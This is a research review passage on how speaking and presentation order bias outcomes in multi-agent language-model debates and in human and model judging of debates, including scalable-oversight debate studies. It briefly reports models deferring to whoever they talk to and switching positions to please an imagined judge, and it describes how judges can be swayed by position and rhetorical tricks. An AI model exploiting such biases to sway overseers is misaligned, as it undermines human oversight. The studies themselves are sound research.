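The first speaker also has an advantage when there are only two agents and no majority to face. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026), in *Beyond Inefficiency*, simulated one-on-one arguments on topics such as whether museums should be free. They gave each agent a side to defend, told it to convince the other, and ran the argument until the two agreed. They mainly studied rudeness, but they also counted how often the agent that spoke first won.

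With Llama 3.1 405B, the starter won 69% of the time when it argued for the proposition and 68% when it argued against. With GPT-OSS 120B, the starter won 66% of the time on either side. Mistral Small 24B showed the weakest effect, at 58% for the proposition and 62% against. Starting helped both sides, so the advantage can't come from one side being easier to defend. If no debate ended in a draw, a Llama agent defending the proposition won 69% of the time when it started and 32% when its opponent did.

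Part of this advantage may arise because the opener has nothing to agree with yet, so the second speaker gets the first chance to end the argument by conceding. Polite arguments lasted about eight or nine messages on average. If every message after the first were equally likely to concede, the opener would win about 54% of arguments of that length. The model is crude, since the real arguments varied much less in length than it implies, but it accounts for only a small part of a 66% or 69% win rate. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest that the rest comes from anchoring and from trained chatbots' tendency to agree with whoever they are talking to, though they tested neither explanation. They also found that a rude agent won between 60% and 75% of the time, so speaking order is not the only thing that affects who wins.

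Speaking first gives much less of an advantage if the next speaker doesn't defer. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models chose between five verdicts, such as blaming the person who posted, blaming everyone or blaming no one. Each pair of models debated both by answering simultaneously and by taking turns, in both orders. A debate stopped as soon as the models agreed, or after four rounds.

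When Claude spoke first and GPT second, they agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time. When GPT spoke first, they agreed only 40% of the time. In the simultaneous debates, where the two models wrote their first verdicts independently, they agreed on 66.1% of the dilemmas. Reading Claude's verdict therefore made GPT more likely to agree with it. Claude wasn't merely holding to its own view, because it agreed with GPT less often after reading GPT's verdict than when the two judged independently. The difference in instructions between the two formats may have contributed to these results, and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

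GPT showed no sign of this in the simultaneous debates, where it changed its first verdict least often of the three models, in only 3.1% of debates with Claude and 0.6% of debates with Gemini. Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate inertia, the tendency to repeat one's own earlier verdict, from within-round conformity, the tendency to choose a verdict that others have already given in the same round. Each additional earlier speaker who chose a verdict multiplied the odds of choosing it by 9.20 for GPT, 5.21 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude, so Claude hardly responded to earlier speakers.

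If each model were evenly split between two verdicts and one earlier speaker had chosen one of them, GPT would choose the same verdict about 90% of the time, Gemini about 84% and Claude about 51%. In further debates with DeepSeek-V3.2, the corresponding odds multiplier was about 0.5, so DeepSeek would choose the same verdict only a third of the time. GPT also had the strongest inertia of the original three models, since having already given a verdict multiplied its odds of repeating it by 8.31. The first round is therefore decisive for a model like GPT, which is easily swayed by earlier speakers until it gives a verdict and then rarely changes it.

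When all three original models debated in sequence, it mattered which models spoke next to each other as well as what position each had. GPT changed its verdict much more often when it spoke directly after Claude. When GPT went first and Claude last, more than 70% of the dilemmas ended with the poster judged not at fault, a verdict GPT already favoured. Moving Claude to second place removed this effect, even though GPT still spoke first. Rotating the speaking positions would not remove this kind of influence. Because these dilemmas have no agreed right answers, the study cannot show whether speaking order makes verdicts better or worse.

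In longer debates, an early advantage may fade. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* had a Republican, a Democrat and a politically neutral agent debate in all six speaking orders. All three agents ran on Llama 3.2. They made opening statements, debated for ten rounds and made closing statements. Another model, Mistral 7B, rated how strongly each statement agreed with a position on the topic, on a scale from 1 to 7.

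Speaking order made a statistically significant difference to the average ratings on abortion (p = 0.00017), climate change (p = 0.000035) and gun violence (p = 0.010), though these p-values don't measure how far attitudes moved. All the agents started out further to the right when the Republican spoke first and further to the left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, attitudes tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened the debate.

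The assigned personalities probably help explain the fading. A Republican agent's instruction keeps pulling it back towards Republican views, whereas an agent answering a science question has no side to return to. The closing statement may also contribute. In a separate comparison, agents moved further in their last message when the researchers told them the debate was ending. The neutral agent moved back towards its opening position, while the Republican moved further from its own.

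After testing the six orders, the researchers ran their main experiments with the neutral agent first, the Republican second and the Democrat last. This stopped a partisan from setting the tone, but also gave the Democrat the last word every time. Their finding that Republican agents drift towards Democratic positions is based only on debates in that order.

### Where waiting helps

*AI Tour Meeting* found an advantage for later speakers. Three Qwen3.5-9B agents planned a group trip for travellers. On its turn, an agent could search for information, ask another agent a question or propose an itinerary, and the others voted on each proposal. The study used 50 groups of travellers with similar preferences, 50 with partly conflicting ones and 50 whose preferences could not all be met. Each group held its meeting three times, with the agents rotating through the seats, for a total of 450 meetings.

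When preferences were similar, how often the other agents accepted a proposal did not differ significantly between seats. At the other two levels of conflict, they accepted proposals from the second and third speakers significantly more often than proposals from the first. The paper suggests that later speakers learn from earlier proposals and votes. Consistent with this, most of the first speaker's successful proposals came after it had asked the others what they wanted, whereas later speakers often succeeded without asking. Greater ability or an easier traveller to represent cannot explain the difference, because the agents were all copies of one small model and the seats rotated.

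In these meetings, the first speaker struggles because it lacks information. Speaking first can also mean giving information away. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as assistants that arrange meetings between people whose calendars are private. Each of five assistants sees one calendar with 16 slots. Three of them have to agree on a time for each meeting, sometimes by moving an existing commitment, and they can exchange messages before each decides. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 Mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

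Zou and colleagues score privacy and disruption separately. For privacy, they assume another assistant starts out 50% confident that each slot is busy, then add up how far its beliefs move towards the truth. If a slot is busy and the other assistant becomes 90% confident of that, the calendar's owner loses 0.4 of a slot's worth of privacy. For disruption, they compare the disruption to each person's calendar with that under the best schedule a program with access to every calendar could find.

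An assistant that speaks first has to suggest a time or describe its calendar before it knows anything about the others, so it will probably lose more privacy. Its schedule may be no worse, though, because the others can use what it reveals to avoid a high-cost slot. The benchmark mainly compares models, not speaking positions, but it does show that saying less can lead to a worse schedule. When some commitments were more costly to move than others, GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its own costs or constraints much less often than the other models (6.3% against 29.2%). It lost relatively little privacy but had the highest excess cost and the most uneven distribution of the burden. Measuring only whether a meeting took place would miss these differences in privacy and schedule quality.

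### Why the favoured seat changes

These experiments differ in what the first speaker lacks and in what counts as success, as well as in the models they use.

| Study | What the opener lacks | What counts as success | Favoured seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | The others' answers to a shared question | The final vote matches the agent's solo answer | First |
| Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold | The opponent's arguments | The opponent gives in | First |
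| Sachdeva and van Nuenen | The others' verdicts | The others adopt the agent's verdict | Depends on who speaks next |
| *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* | The others' opening statements | Attitudes move towards the agent's side | First, mainly early on |
| *AI Tour Meeting* | The others' preferences | The others accept the agent's proposal | Second or third, if preferences conflict |

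Anchoring fits the first two rows best. An anchored agent no longer finds the answer it would have found alone. Anchoring needs only one earlier message, which is all the second speaker in a one-on-one argument has read. But Claude and DeepSeek did not move towards the verdicts they read, which they should have done if anchoring worked the same way on every model. A study of relevance labelling also found no first-speaker effect.

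Conformity is a different process, in which an agent could still reach its own answer but goes along with the others instead. The debate about the shaft looks like an example. Gemini 2.5 Flash read the same two wrong answers under both prompts but still found the right one with the low-agreeableness prompt, so reading the messages was not enough to make it lose the answer. The broader results also suggest conformity, since a prompt about yielding raised or lowered influence as intended for both strong and weak agents. Conformity also explains why the order of neighbours matters, because the advantage of a position depends on how readily the next agent defers.

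The evidence doesn't rule out a mixture of anchoring and conformity. A prompt that encourages an agent to look for flaws may also make it reason more carefully, which would reduce anchoring as well as conformity. The agents in the experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Sachdeva and van Nuenen read explanations along with answers, so some may have changed their answers because the argument was convincing. Showing the next agent only the answer would help separate deference from persuasion.

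Later speakers do better at planning trips because of the kind of information they gain by waiting, not because of anchoring or conformity. In the travel meetings, each agent knows what its own traveller wants, and the others need that information. In a multiple-choice test, every agent has the full question from the start, so an agent that waits learns only what the others think. If this explanation is right, the advantage of waiting should disappear when everyone wants the same thing, and the meetings with similar preferences showed no significant difference between seats. The advantage should also shrink if each agent receives a list of the others' preferences before the meeting starts, which would be easy to test.

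Speaking last could also help with factual questions, if the last speaker used the earlier answers to catch mistakes. Teams with the strong agent last did score higher than the strong model alone, so hearing the others first was not only harmful. They would have scored higher still with the strong agent first, where it could give its own answer before reading the others' and revise it in the next round. Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested position in the text separately. They rearranged finished answers in the prompt, without changing what each agent had known when it answered, and found that later answers carried more weight.

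Differences in how success is defined may explain some of the remaining disagreement. A traveller's agent can shape the final plan without proposing it. In one meeting from a separate experiment in *AI Tour Meeting*, the others twice rejected a proposal from an agent called Noah. An agent called Leila then proposed an itinerary on his behalf that included what he wanted. Under acceptance rates, that plan would count as Leila's, although much of its content came from Noah. Early speakers could likewise shape the discussion while later speakers win the votes. Speaking first would then look like an advantage when measured by influence on the plan, but a disadvantage when measured by acceptance rates.

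In its experiment on conflicting preferences, *AI Tour Meeting* had a language model rate each traveller's satisfaction with the final itinerary from 1 to 10. Comparing such ratings by speaking position in the rotated meetings would help show whether agents that speak later get more of what their travellers want, or only get more of their own proposals accepted.

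## Experiments that move finished messages within the text

Changing the speaking order also changes the messages. To measure the effect of presentation order alone, researchers collect the messages first, then rearrange them without changing the wording and give them to a reader. If the reader's answers vary more between arrangements than between identical runs, the cause must be the position of the messages in the prompt.

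Simultaneous debate suits this test for only one exchange, because only the first answers are independent. The agents revise those answers after reading them in a given arrangement, so the arrangement influences the next round's messages.

### An early swap test

*Let Models Speak Ciphers* (2023) included a small test of this kind. In the paper's method, CIPHER, two debaters exchange averaged word vectors (the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words) instead of text. Each debater normally saw the other's answer before its own. The researchers reversed this order and compared accuracy, both for CIPHER and for ordinary text debate.

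The swap made a negligible difference when the debaters ran at similar temperatures, but could make a significant one when the temperatures were far apart. A higher temperature makes a model's choice of words more random. Two copies of a model at similar temperatures tend to give answers of similar quality, so it probably matters little which comes last. If one copy is much more erratic, its position determines whether the better or the worse answer gets the extra weight.

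CIPHER often worked best with widely spaced temperatures. On arithmetic problems, for example, the researchers' search for good settings yielded temperatures of 0.15 and 1.75 for the two debaters. The settings that helped the method most could therefore also make it more sensitive to presentation order.

### Correct answers first or last

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, ran a much larger test. In their main comparison, ten copies of a model followed the simultaneous procedure of Du and colleagues and revised their answers once. They compared four ways of arranging the agents:

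- **Fixed:** the agents keep the same positions throughout.
- **Random:** the program shuffles the positions before each debate.
- **Truth First:** agents with correct answers come first.
- **Truth Last:** agents with correct answers come last.

Truth First and Truth Last require the answer key, so they can show how much position matters but cannot be used on a question whose answer is unknown.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison 20 times with two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to put several objects in order from clues in one set of puzzles and identify a geometric shape from a text description in the other. Truth Last was significantly more accurate than the other arrangements (p < 0.0001). The preprint, by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), names Truth First as the best arrangement in one sentence and Truth Last in the next. The published version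 corrects this error, and the accuracy figures in both versions support Truth Last.

They then tested nine models on both sets of puzzles and on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The table shows some of the results as percentages of questions answered correctly. The vote without debate is a majority vote over independent answers.

| Model and task | Vote without debate | Debate in the usual order | Debate with Truth Last |
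|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordering puzzles | 54.0 | 41.2 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordering puzzles | 60.2 | 70.4 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, shapes | 74.0 | 65.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen-Plus, shapes | 54.8 | 65.2 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, ordering puzzles | 82.4 | 87.2 | 90.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, MATH500 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 76.4 |

The largest gains over the usual order were 24.4 points for the DeepSeek model on shapes and 22.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B on both sets of puzzles. Averaged over the nine models, the gain was about 9 points on ordering puzzles, 11 on shapes and 3 on MATH500. For Qwen2.5-3B on ordering puzzles, debate looked worse or better than a simple vote depending on the presentation order.

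A low starting score doesn't by itself make a model sensitive to order. Qwen-Plus and the DeepSeek model both scored 65.2% on shapes in the usual order, but Truth Last added only 4.4 points for Qwen-Plus. Position can affect the result only if the agents give different answers. Voting raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 62.4% for a single answer to 74.0%, but raised Qwen-Plus's only from 52.4% to 54.8%. Copies of Qwen-Plus probably repeated the same mistakes more often, which left fewer correct answers to move to the end.

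Accuracy did not differ significantly between fixed and random order. This is expected with identical copies of a model, since no position regularly holds a better agent. The result suggests that shuffling alone won't make a group of copies more accurate, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from randomising when one agent is stronger or more error-prone than the rest.

The two arrangements did differ in how far the final answers spread out, which Zhang and colleagues measured as entropy. If *p*ᵢ is the share of agents giving answer *i*, then

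entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Entropy is 0 when all ten agents give the same answer and about 0.92 when they split eight, one and one. It was lowest under Truth Last, higher under fixed order and higher still under random order. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an orderly arrangement helps agents agree. But the shuffle may have shown agents different orders, so that position pushed them towards different answers, while a shared order pushes them all towards the same one. Zhang and colleagues' description of the random arrangement doesn't make clear whether agents saw different orders.

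Agreement is also a poor sign of accuracy here. Truth First produced less accurate answers, but on the shape puzzles, copies of Qwen2.5-3B agreed more closely under it than under fixed or random order.

### Eighty answers in one prompt

The researchers tested how many late answers it takes to overturn earlier ones. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer ordering puzzles 400 times each, collected 40 correct and 40 incorrect answers for each puzzle, then showed the model longer and longer lists of them. They sampled ten replies to each list and repeated the experiment five times. The preprint gives detailed results for three puzzles. The table shows how often the model answered correctly after reading all 80 answers.

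| Puzzle | 40 correct, then 40 incorrect | Alternating, with an incorrect answer last | 40 incorrect, then 40 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages of vehicles | 0% | 56% | 94% |
| Prices of fruit | 4% | 44% | 100% |
| Books on a shelf | 2% | 14% | 78% |

In every column, the model read equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, yet it nearly always agreed with whichever group came last. Counting votes would have given it no reason to prefer either group.

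A few incorrect answers at the end of the text could outweigh a clear majority of correct ones. After reading 40 correct answers alone, the model was right at least 98% of the time on all three puzzles. Adding ten incorrect answers at the end cut this to about 50% on the vehicle and fruit puzzles, although correct answers still outnumbered incorrect ones by four to one. On the book puzzle, adding six cut accuracy to 54%. With 20 incorrect answers at the end, accuracy was between 8% and 32%, which supports Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that a minority half the size of the majority can reverse a result.

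Alternating correct and incorrect answers did not remove the recency effect, because one of them still had to come last. On the vehicle puzzle, one correct answer followed by one incorrect answer gave 6% accuracy. A second correct answer at the end raised this to 94%, and a second incorrect one lowered it to 4%. After one answer of each kind, accuracy was 4% on the book puzzle but 78% on the fruit puzzle. The size of the effect therefore depends on the question as well as the position, and three puzzles are too few to estimate it in general.

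### Putting the most agreed answer last

Zhang and colleagues also designed a method that doesn't need the answer key. Multi-Agent Debate Consistency (MADC) uses agreement among the agents as a substitute for correctness:

1. Every agent answers the question independently.
2. The program gives each agent a score for how many of the others agree with it. Formally, agent *i*'s score is Σ Pr(*V*ᵢ = *V*ₖ), summed over every other agent *k*, where *V* is an agent's current answer.
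3. The program puts the agent with the highest score last and arranges the others before it, from lowest score to highest.
4. All the agents read the answers in this order and revise their own.
5. If another debate round follows, the program calculates new scores and rearranges the agents again.

Suppose five agents answer X, three answer Y and two answer Z. Each agent that chose X agrees with four others, so it scores 4, while those that chose Y score 2 and those that chose Z score 1. MADC therefore orders them Z, Z, Y, Y, Y, X, X, X, X, X. This is the order intended under Truth Last if X is correct, but it puts the right answer in the weakest position if Z is correct.

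In an example from the preprint about handshakes at a curling championship, an agent that had answered 306 read six other answers in the order 324, 306, 306, 162, 162, 162. It then changed its answer to 162, which is correct. Counting the agent's original answer, 306 and 162 were tied at three each, and the algorithm has no rule for breaking such a tie. If 306 had come last, the agent might have kept its original answer.

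Across the nine models and three tasks, MADC improved on the usual order in 24 of 27 comparisons and matched it in the other three. Its average gain was 2.3 points, compared with 7.8 for Truth Last. The published paper's text reports a gain of 3.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B on ordering puzzles, but the accuracies in its table, 70.4% and 72.0%, give a gain of 1.6 points.

A majority vote without debate is a harder test, because MADC relies on the same agreement that a vote counts. MADC was more accurate than the vote in 21 comparisons, less accurate in five and equal in one. Its three largest gains over ordinary debate, between 8.8 and 9.6 points, all came where ordinary debate had done much worse than voting, so MADC mostly recovered accuracy that debate had lost. For example, debate lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy on shapes from 74.0% to 65.2%, and MADC raised it to 74.8%. For Qwen2.5-7B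 on ordering puzzles, however, debate was already ten points better than voting, and MADC added a little more.

The case for exploiting order is that some answer has to come last, and if readers give that position extra weight, it makes sense to put the answer most likely to be right there. MADC needs no new prompts or extra messages from the models. It also seems to work better in larger groups, where agreement is more informative. With three copies of Qwen2.5-7B on shapes, it lowered accuracy from 59.2% to 58.0%, but with ten it raised accuracy from 64.8% to 68.4%.

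The most common answer may be a mistake that copies of one model share. MADC then puts that mistake in the most favourable position, so a correct minority has to overcome both the position and the larger number of votes. If every agent adopted whichever answer came last, MADC would produce the same result as a vote before the debate, and the agents would gain nothing from reading each other's reasoning. The published averages combine questions where the leading answer was right with questions where it was wrong, so they don't show how often MADC suppressed a correct minority.

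The problem can grow in later rounds. Zhang and colleagues justify the score by arguing that independent agents are unlikely to converge on the same error, but the agents are no longer independent after the first exchange. Some may agree only because they read the same answer last. MADC would then count that agreement as evidence and put the answer last again.

### When the reader forms its view

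Late messages do not always have the advantage. This may depend partly on when the reader forms an opinion, since someone who updates after every piece of evidence may weigh it differently from someone who gives one verdict at the end.

Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested this on people judging a criminal case. The 159 participants read four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, with either side first. Those who gave a judgment after each piece put the probability of guilt at 67% on average when the prosecution came last, but 48% when the defence did. Those who judged each side's evidence as a whole showed no significant order effect. In a second study, participants judged the first side piece by piece and the second side all at once, and the order effect again did not appear. The recency effect in people therefore seems to depend on judging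 the later evidence one piece at a time.

Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths (2026), in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, tested whether timing affects language models in the same way. Many models diverged from the human pattern, so asking for one verdict at the end can't be assumed to remove order effects in models as it did in people. Newer models also showed stronger position biases than their predecessors. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested are no longer recent, but later ones can't be assumed to be free of the problem.

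The debate protocol determines when an agent responds to the messages it reads. An agent that reads nine answers and then revises its own gives one response to the whole set. In a sequential debate, an agent responds to some messages in one round and to others in the next, with its own earlier answer in between. The same model may therefore have a different position bias in the two formats.

How models work also gives reason to expect advantages at both ends. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained models to recall lists and traced the recency effect to tasks that mainly require recent information. The primacy effect seemed to depend on processing text strictly from beginning to end. A model that worked this way strongly favoured early items, whereas T5, whose encoder can use both earlier and later text, showed no primacy effect. Most chatbots process text from beginning to end, so both effects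 can occur in the same prompt.

The dominant effect can change with the material. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that models favoured early or late options depending on the options' quality. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, found that the bias also depends on how much of the available context the text fills. A result from a prompt with 80 worked solutions may therefore not hold for one with three short messages.

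Having a model reason before answering can also slightly reduce the weight it gives to early evidence relative to later evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same evidence at four positions among neutral passages. In each of two pairs of models, adding written reasoning lowered the belief produced by evidence in the first position, relative to later positions, by about half a decibel. On the usual scale for odds, that is roughly a change from 50% to 47%. A classifier that gave no written probability showed the largest position effect of any model tested, even though its probabilities were the most accurate overall.

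### Last in the text, first to speak

The advantage for answers placed last in the text is compatible with the first-speaker advantage that Xu and colleagues found, because their sequential debates were the only ones in which the first message could change what later agents wrote.

A recency effect can even give the first speaker an advantage. Suppose three agents speak once each and then take a majority vote. On their own, two would answer 595 and one would answer 455. Each agent considers only the latest message it has read, and if the answer in that message differs from its own, the agent switches to it 70% of the time.

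If the agent with 455 speaks first, its message is the only one the second speaker reads, and therefore the latest. The second speaker adopts 455 with probability 70%, which makes a majority. If the second speaker keeps 595, the third reads that last and keeps 595 too. The group therefore answers 455 in 70% of debates. If the agent with 455 speaks second, it has to keep its answer (30%) and then persuade the third speaker (70%), so the group answers 455 in 21% of debates. If it speaks last, the other two have already settled on 595, so the group answers 595.

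Suppose all three agents write their answers independently, and a fourth agent with the same habit reads them. If 455 comes first in the text, the last message is 595. If 455 comes last, the reader adopts it 70% of the time. The habit therefore favours the first speaker in a sequential debate and the last message in a rearranged prompt.

Anchoring or conformity could also produce the result Xu and colleagues found, so this example doesn't prove that recency caused it. It does show why a remedy for one effect can worsen the other. If the third speaker in the sequential example read the newest message first, the opening message would come last in its prompt. The third speaker would then adopt 455 with probability 70% even if the second had kept 595, and the first speaker's chance of winning would rise from 70% to 91%. The second speaker's prompt contains only one message, so changing the presentation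 order wouldn't affect it.

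## Experiments with judges who read a finished debate

In the experiments described so far, the readers were debaters, and what they read changed what they wrote next. A judge who reads a finished debate only gives a verdict, but the order of the turns can still affect it.

Early tests found that language models often favoured whoever came later. In *Debatrix* (2024), GPT-4 judged British Parliamentary debates, in which two teams speak in an opening half and two more in a closing half, and always chose the closing half. Another 2024 study found that GPT-3.5 favoured the side placed second. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges also systematically preferred one position, though it was sometimes the first and sometimes the second.

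The British Parliamentary result has two possible causes. The closing teams had heard the opening half before they spoke, and their speeches came last in the text. Changing the order can help separate these causes, but researchers use "swapping the order" for two different procedures.

### Two kinds of swap

Khan and colleagues showed the judge each finished debate twice, swapping the order of the two debaters' arguments the second time. This works because the debaters argued simultaneously in each round, so neither argument replied to the other.

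Kenton and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, instead generated a new debate with the speaking order reversed. This is the only workable swap in a sequential debate, because moving the second speaker's reply above the argument it answers would make the exchange incoherent.

| | Same debate in the other order | New debate with the speakers reversed |
|---|---|---|
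| What changes | Where each argument appears | Where each argument appears, what each side can respond to, and the arguments themselves |
| What it balances | The judge's preference for a place in the text | That preference and any advantage from speaking later |
| What it leaves | Anything a debater gained from hearing its opponent first | Chance differences between the two debates |
| Extra cost for two debaters and three rounds | One reading by the judge | Six messages and one reading |

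Either swap produces two verdicts, which may conflict. Counting a conflict as a tie prevents position from deciding the winner but leaves the question unanswered. Averaging the judge's confidence over the two readings gives an answer more often, but a very confident verdict in one order can still outweigh the other.

The type of swap also affects how to interpret a consistency test. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025), which uses debate to detect misinformation, tests whether the verdict stays the same when the sides change order. A changed verdict points to the judge as the cause if the speeches are the same in both versions, but it may come from the debaters if they write new speeches.

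### No difference in average accuracy

Kenton and colleagues tested turn order and swapping on a much wider range of material than Khan and colleagues did. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images. Each question had two possible answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually played both debaters, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

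The judges were about equally accurate whether the debaters took turns or wrote simultaneously. Using both orders instead of one also made no significant difference to average accuracy. Kenton and colleagues concluded that any advantage from speaking second was unimportant and that randomising the position of the answers was enough.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of position bias, however, because the correct answer was equally likely to come first or second. Suppose an unbiased judge would be right 70% of the time. A judge that favours the second side might be right 85% of the time when the correct answer comes second and 55% when it comes first. Its average is still 70%, but reversing the order would change its verdict on at least 30% of the questions.

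Kenton and colleagues also measured the bias directly by numbering the answers 1 and 2 and averaging each judge's choices. A judge with no preference would average 1.5, while one that chose the second answer 60% of the time would average 1.6. Judges often showed a preference, and it was stronger in debates than in the other formats. Using both orders didn't change this average, since the judge has the same preference each time it reads, and only slightly reduced the variance.

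These results therefore match Khan and colleagues' finding that judges have a position bias. Khan and colleagues had more reason to judge every debate twice. When they used only one order, they always put the correct answer first, so position bias would have distorted even the average accuracy.

Turn style may also have made no difference because the judges gained little from rebuttals. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy either, so the extra rebuttal that sequential debate gives the second speaker may have been worth little.

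### When the second debater wins

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran a more direct test by measuring how often each speaker won. They used questions without agreed answers, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They began with 300 questions and kept the 145 on which every model's opinion stayed consistent when the question was reworded.

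The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each debater spoke three times, for about 200 words each time. In the sequential version, the second debater could answer all three of the first debater's speeches, while the first could answer only two of the second's. In the simultaneous version, each debater could answer two of the other's speeches.

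Every pair of models had two sequential debates on each question, with a different model opening each time. If order made no difference, the second debater would win about 145 of each pair's 290 debates. It won significantly more than that in five of the six pairs. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Since o3 won 76% of those debates, fewer of them were probably close enough for order to change the result.

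With 290 debates, winning 163, or 56%, is enough for statistical significance at the 5% level, so a significant result doesn't have to mean a large advantage. The direction of the result agrees with the last-mover advantage that Kovařík and Carey derived for ideal debaters, but a flaw in the experiment could produce the same pattern even if order had no effect.

The opener always chose which position to defend, and the second debater had to take the other. Before the opener chose, the researchers described a judge whose character was likely to clash with the model's own opinion. In one example, the model put duty first, and the supposed judge was a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. Models often switched to the position such a judge would like. The real judge had no such character and was told to remain objective.

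Openers therefore often defended a position that was chosen to please an absent judge and tended to contradict their own opinion. Carro and colleagues found that models were less persuasive when arguing against their own opinions, so the second debater may often have won because it had the easier side.

Reversing the speakers doesn't always correct this. If both models choose the same position when they open, that position goes first in both debates. Suppose, as an invented example, that the judge ignores order and always prefers the same position on a given question. On 30% of questions, both models open with the position the judge dislikes, so the second debater wins both debates. On 10%, both open with the position the judge prefers, so the second debater loses both. On the remaining 60%, the models open with different positions, and the second debater wins one of the two debates. Overall,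 the second debater wins 60% of debates, or 174 of 290, without any order effect. A significant result could therefore come entirely from the choice of positions.

The judge's verdicts depended heavily on which position each debater argued. Across the 12 sequential debates on a question, the judge chose the same position 85.9% of the time on average. If each position had been argued second equally often, the second debater could have won at most about 64% of debates. That is the 50% it would win if order had no effect, plus the 14% of verdicts that went against the judge's usual choice. So even if there was a real order effect, most verdicts probably didn't depend on it.

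Separating order from position would require each model to defend each position twice, once speaking first and once speaking second. With six pairs of models, that means 24 sequential debates per question instead of 12. The simultaneous debates were better balanced because each model in a pair defended both positions and the judge read every debate in both orders, which produced 24 verdicts from 12 debates.

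In those simultaneous debates, Carro and colleagues averaged the two readings to remove any effect of presentation order, but they did not report how often the judge chose the side shown second. That figure would show how much Claude 3.5 Haiku favours later text when neither side has an extra rebuttal. A strong preference would suggest that the second debater's advantage in sequential debate comes partly from being shown second.

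Format had less effect on which models did best. On Elo ratings, a scale that predicts the winner from the difference between two scores, o3 came first and Claude Sonnet 4 second in both formats. The ratings imply that GPT-4o would beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 49% of sequential debates and 58% of simultaneous ones. Since every model opened equally often against each opponent, even a large advantage for the second speaker could leave the ranking almost unchanged.

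### When people favour the first speaker

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found the opposite advantage in human judges. The debates were about four short detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges had not read the story, so they had to rely on the debaters' accounts, and they earned a small bonus for choosing the right side.

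Each debate had six speeches, in which both sides described the events, then both made an accusation, and then both gave a rebuttal. The study used 68 debates, 17 for each of four stories. For each story, one debate was plain, and in the other 16 one side used a rhetorical trick: repeatedly returning to an early point, committing a logical fallacy, using jargon or making a longer argument. After exclusions, the analysis covered 369 people who had each read one debate.

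People were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. Among the 72 people who read a plain debate, the figures were 75% and 32%, though the 95% confidence interval for that gap is wide, from about 22 to 63 percentage points. Across all debates, people chose the first speaker about 61% of the time, 11 points more than if order had made no difference. The rhetorical tricks, which were the main subject of the study, shifted verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side that used them.

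Liu and colleagues describe speaking order as balanced because the culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. But the order never changed within a story, so comparing the two orders also means comparing two different pairs of stories, and the culprit may have been easier to identify in one pair.

Other data from the study help to test this explanation. The stories come from a website where readers vote on who is guilty after reading the full text. The table shows what share of the guilty votes for the two suspects in the debate went to the culprit, and how often people and models chose the culprit after reading a debate. The human figures by story cover only the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed. The model figures combine the verdicts of six language models on all 17 versions of each story.

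| Story | Culprit's accuser | Website readers' votes for the culprit | People correct after the debate | Models correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 84% | 72% | 51% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 53% | 66% | 34% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 58% | 29% | 56% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 86% | 51% | 71% |

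The website votes suggest that the two pairs of stories were about equally hard. Each pair has one easy story, where the culprit received about 85% of the votes, and one hard story, where the culprit received 50–60%. People who read the debates did better when the culprit's accuser spoke first, both for the easy stories (72% against 51%) and for the hard ones (66% against 29%). The difficulty of the original stories is therefore less likely to explain the whole gap.

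But a story that is easy to solve in full may be hard to solve from a debate, which includes only selected facts. In *The Diamond Necklace*, the important clue was that the thief's high heels would have left marks in the bedroom carpet. In that story, 85% of the people who based their verdict on physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the others. People rarely mentioned physical evidence in the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke second, so the accuser may have had more convincing material in the stories where it happened to speak first.

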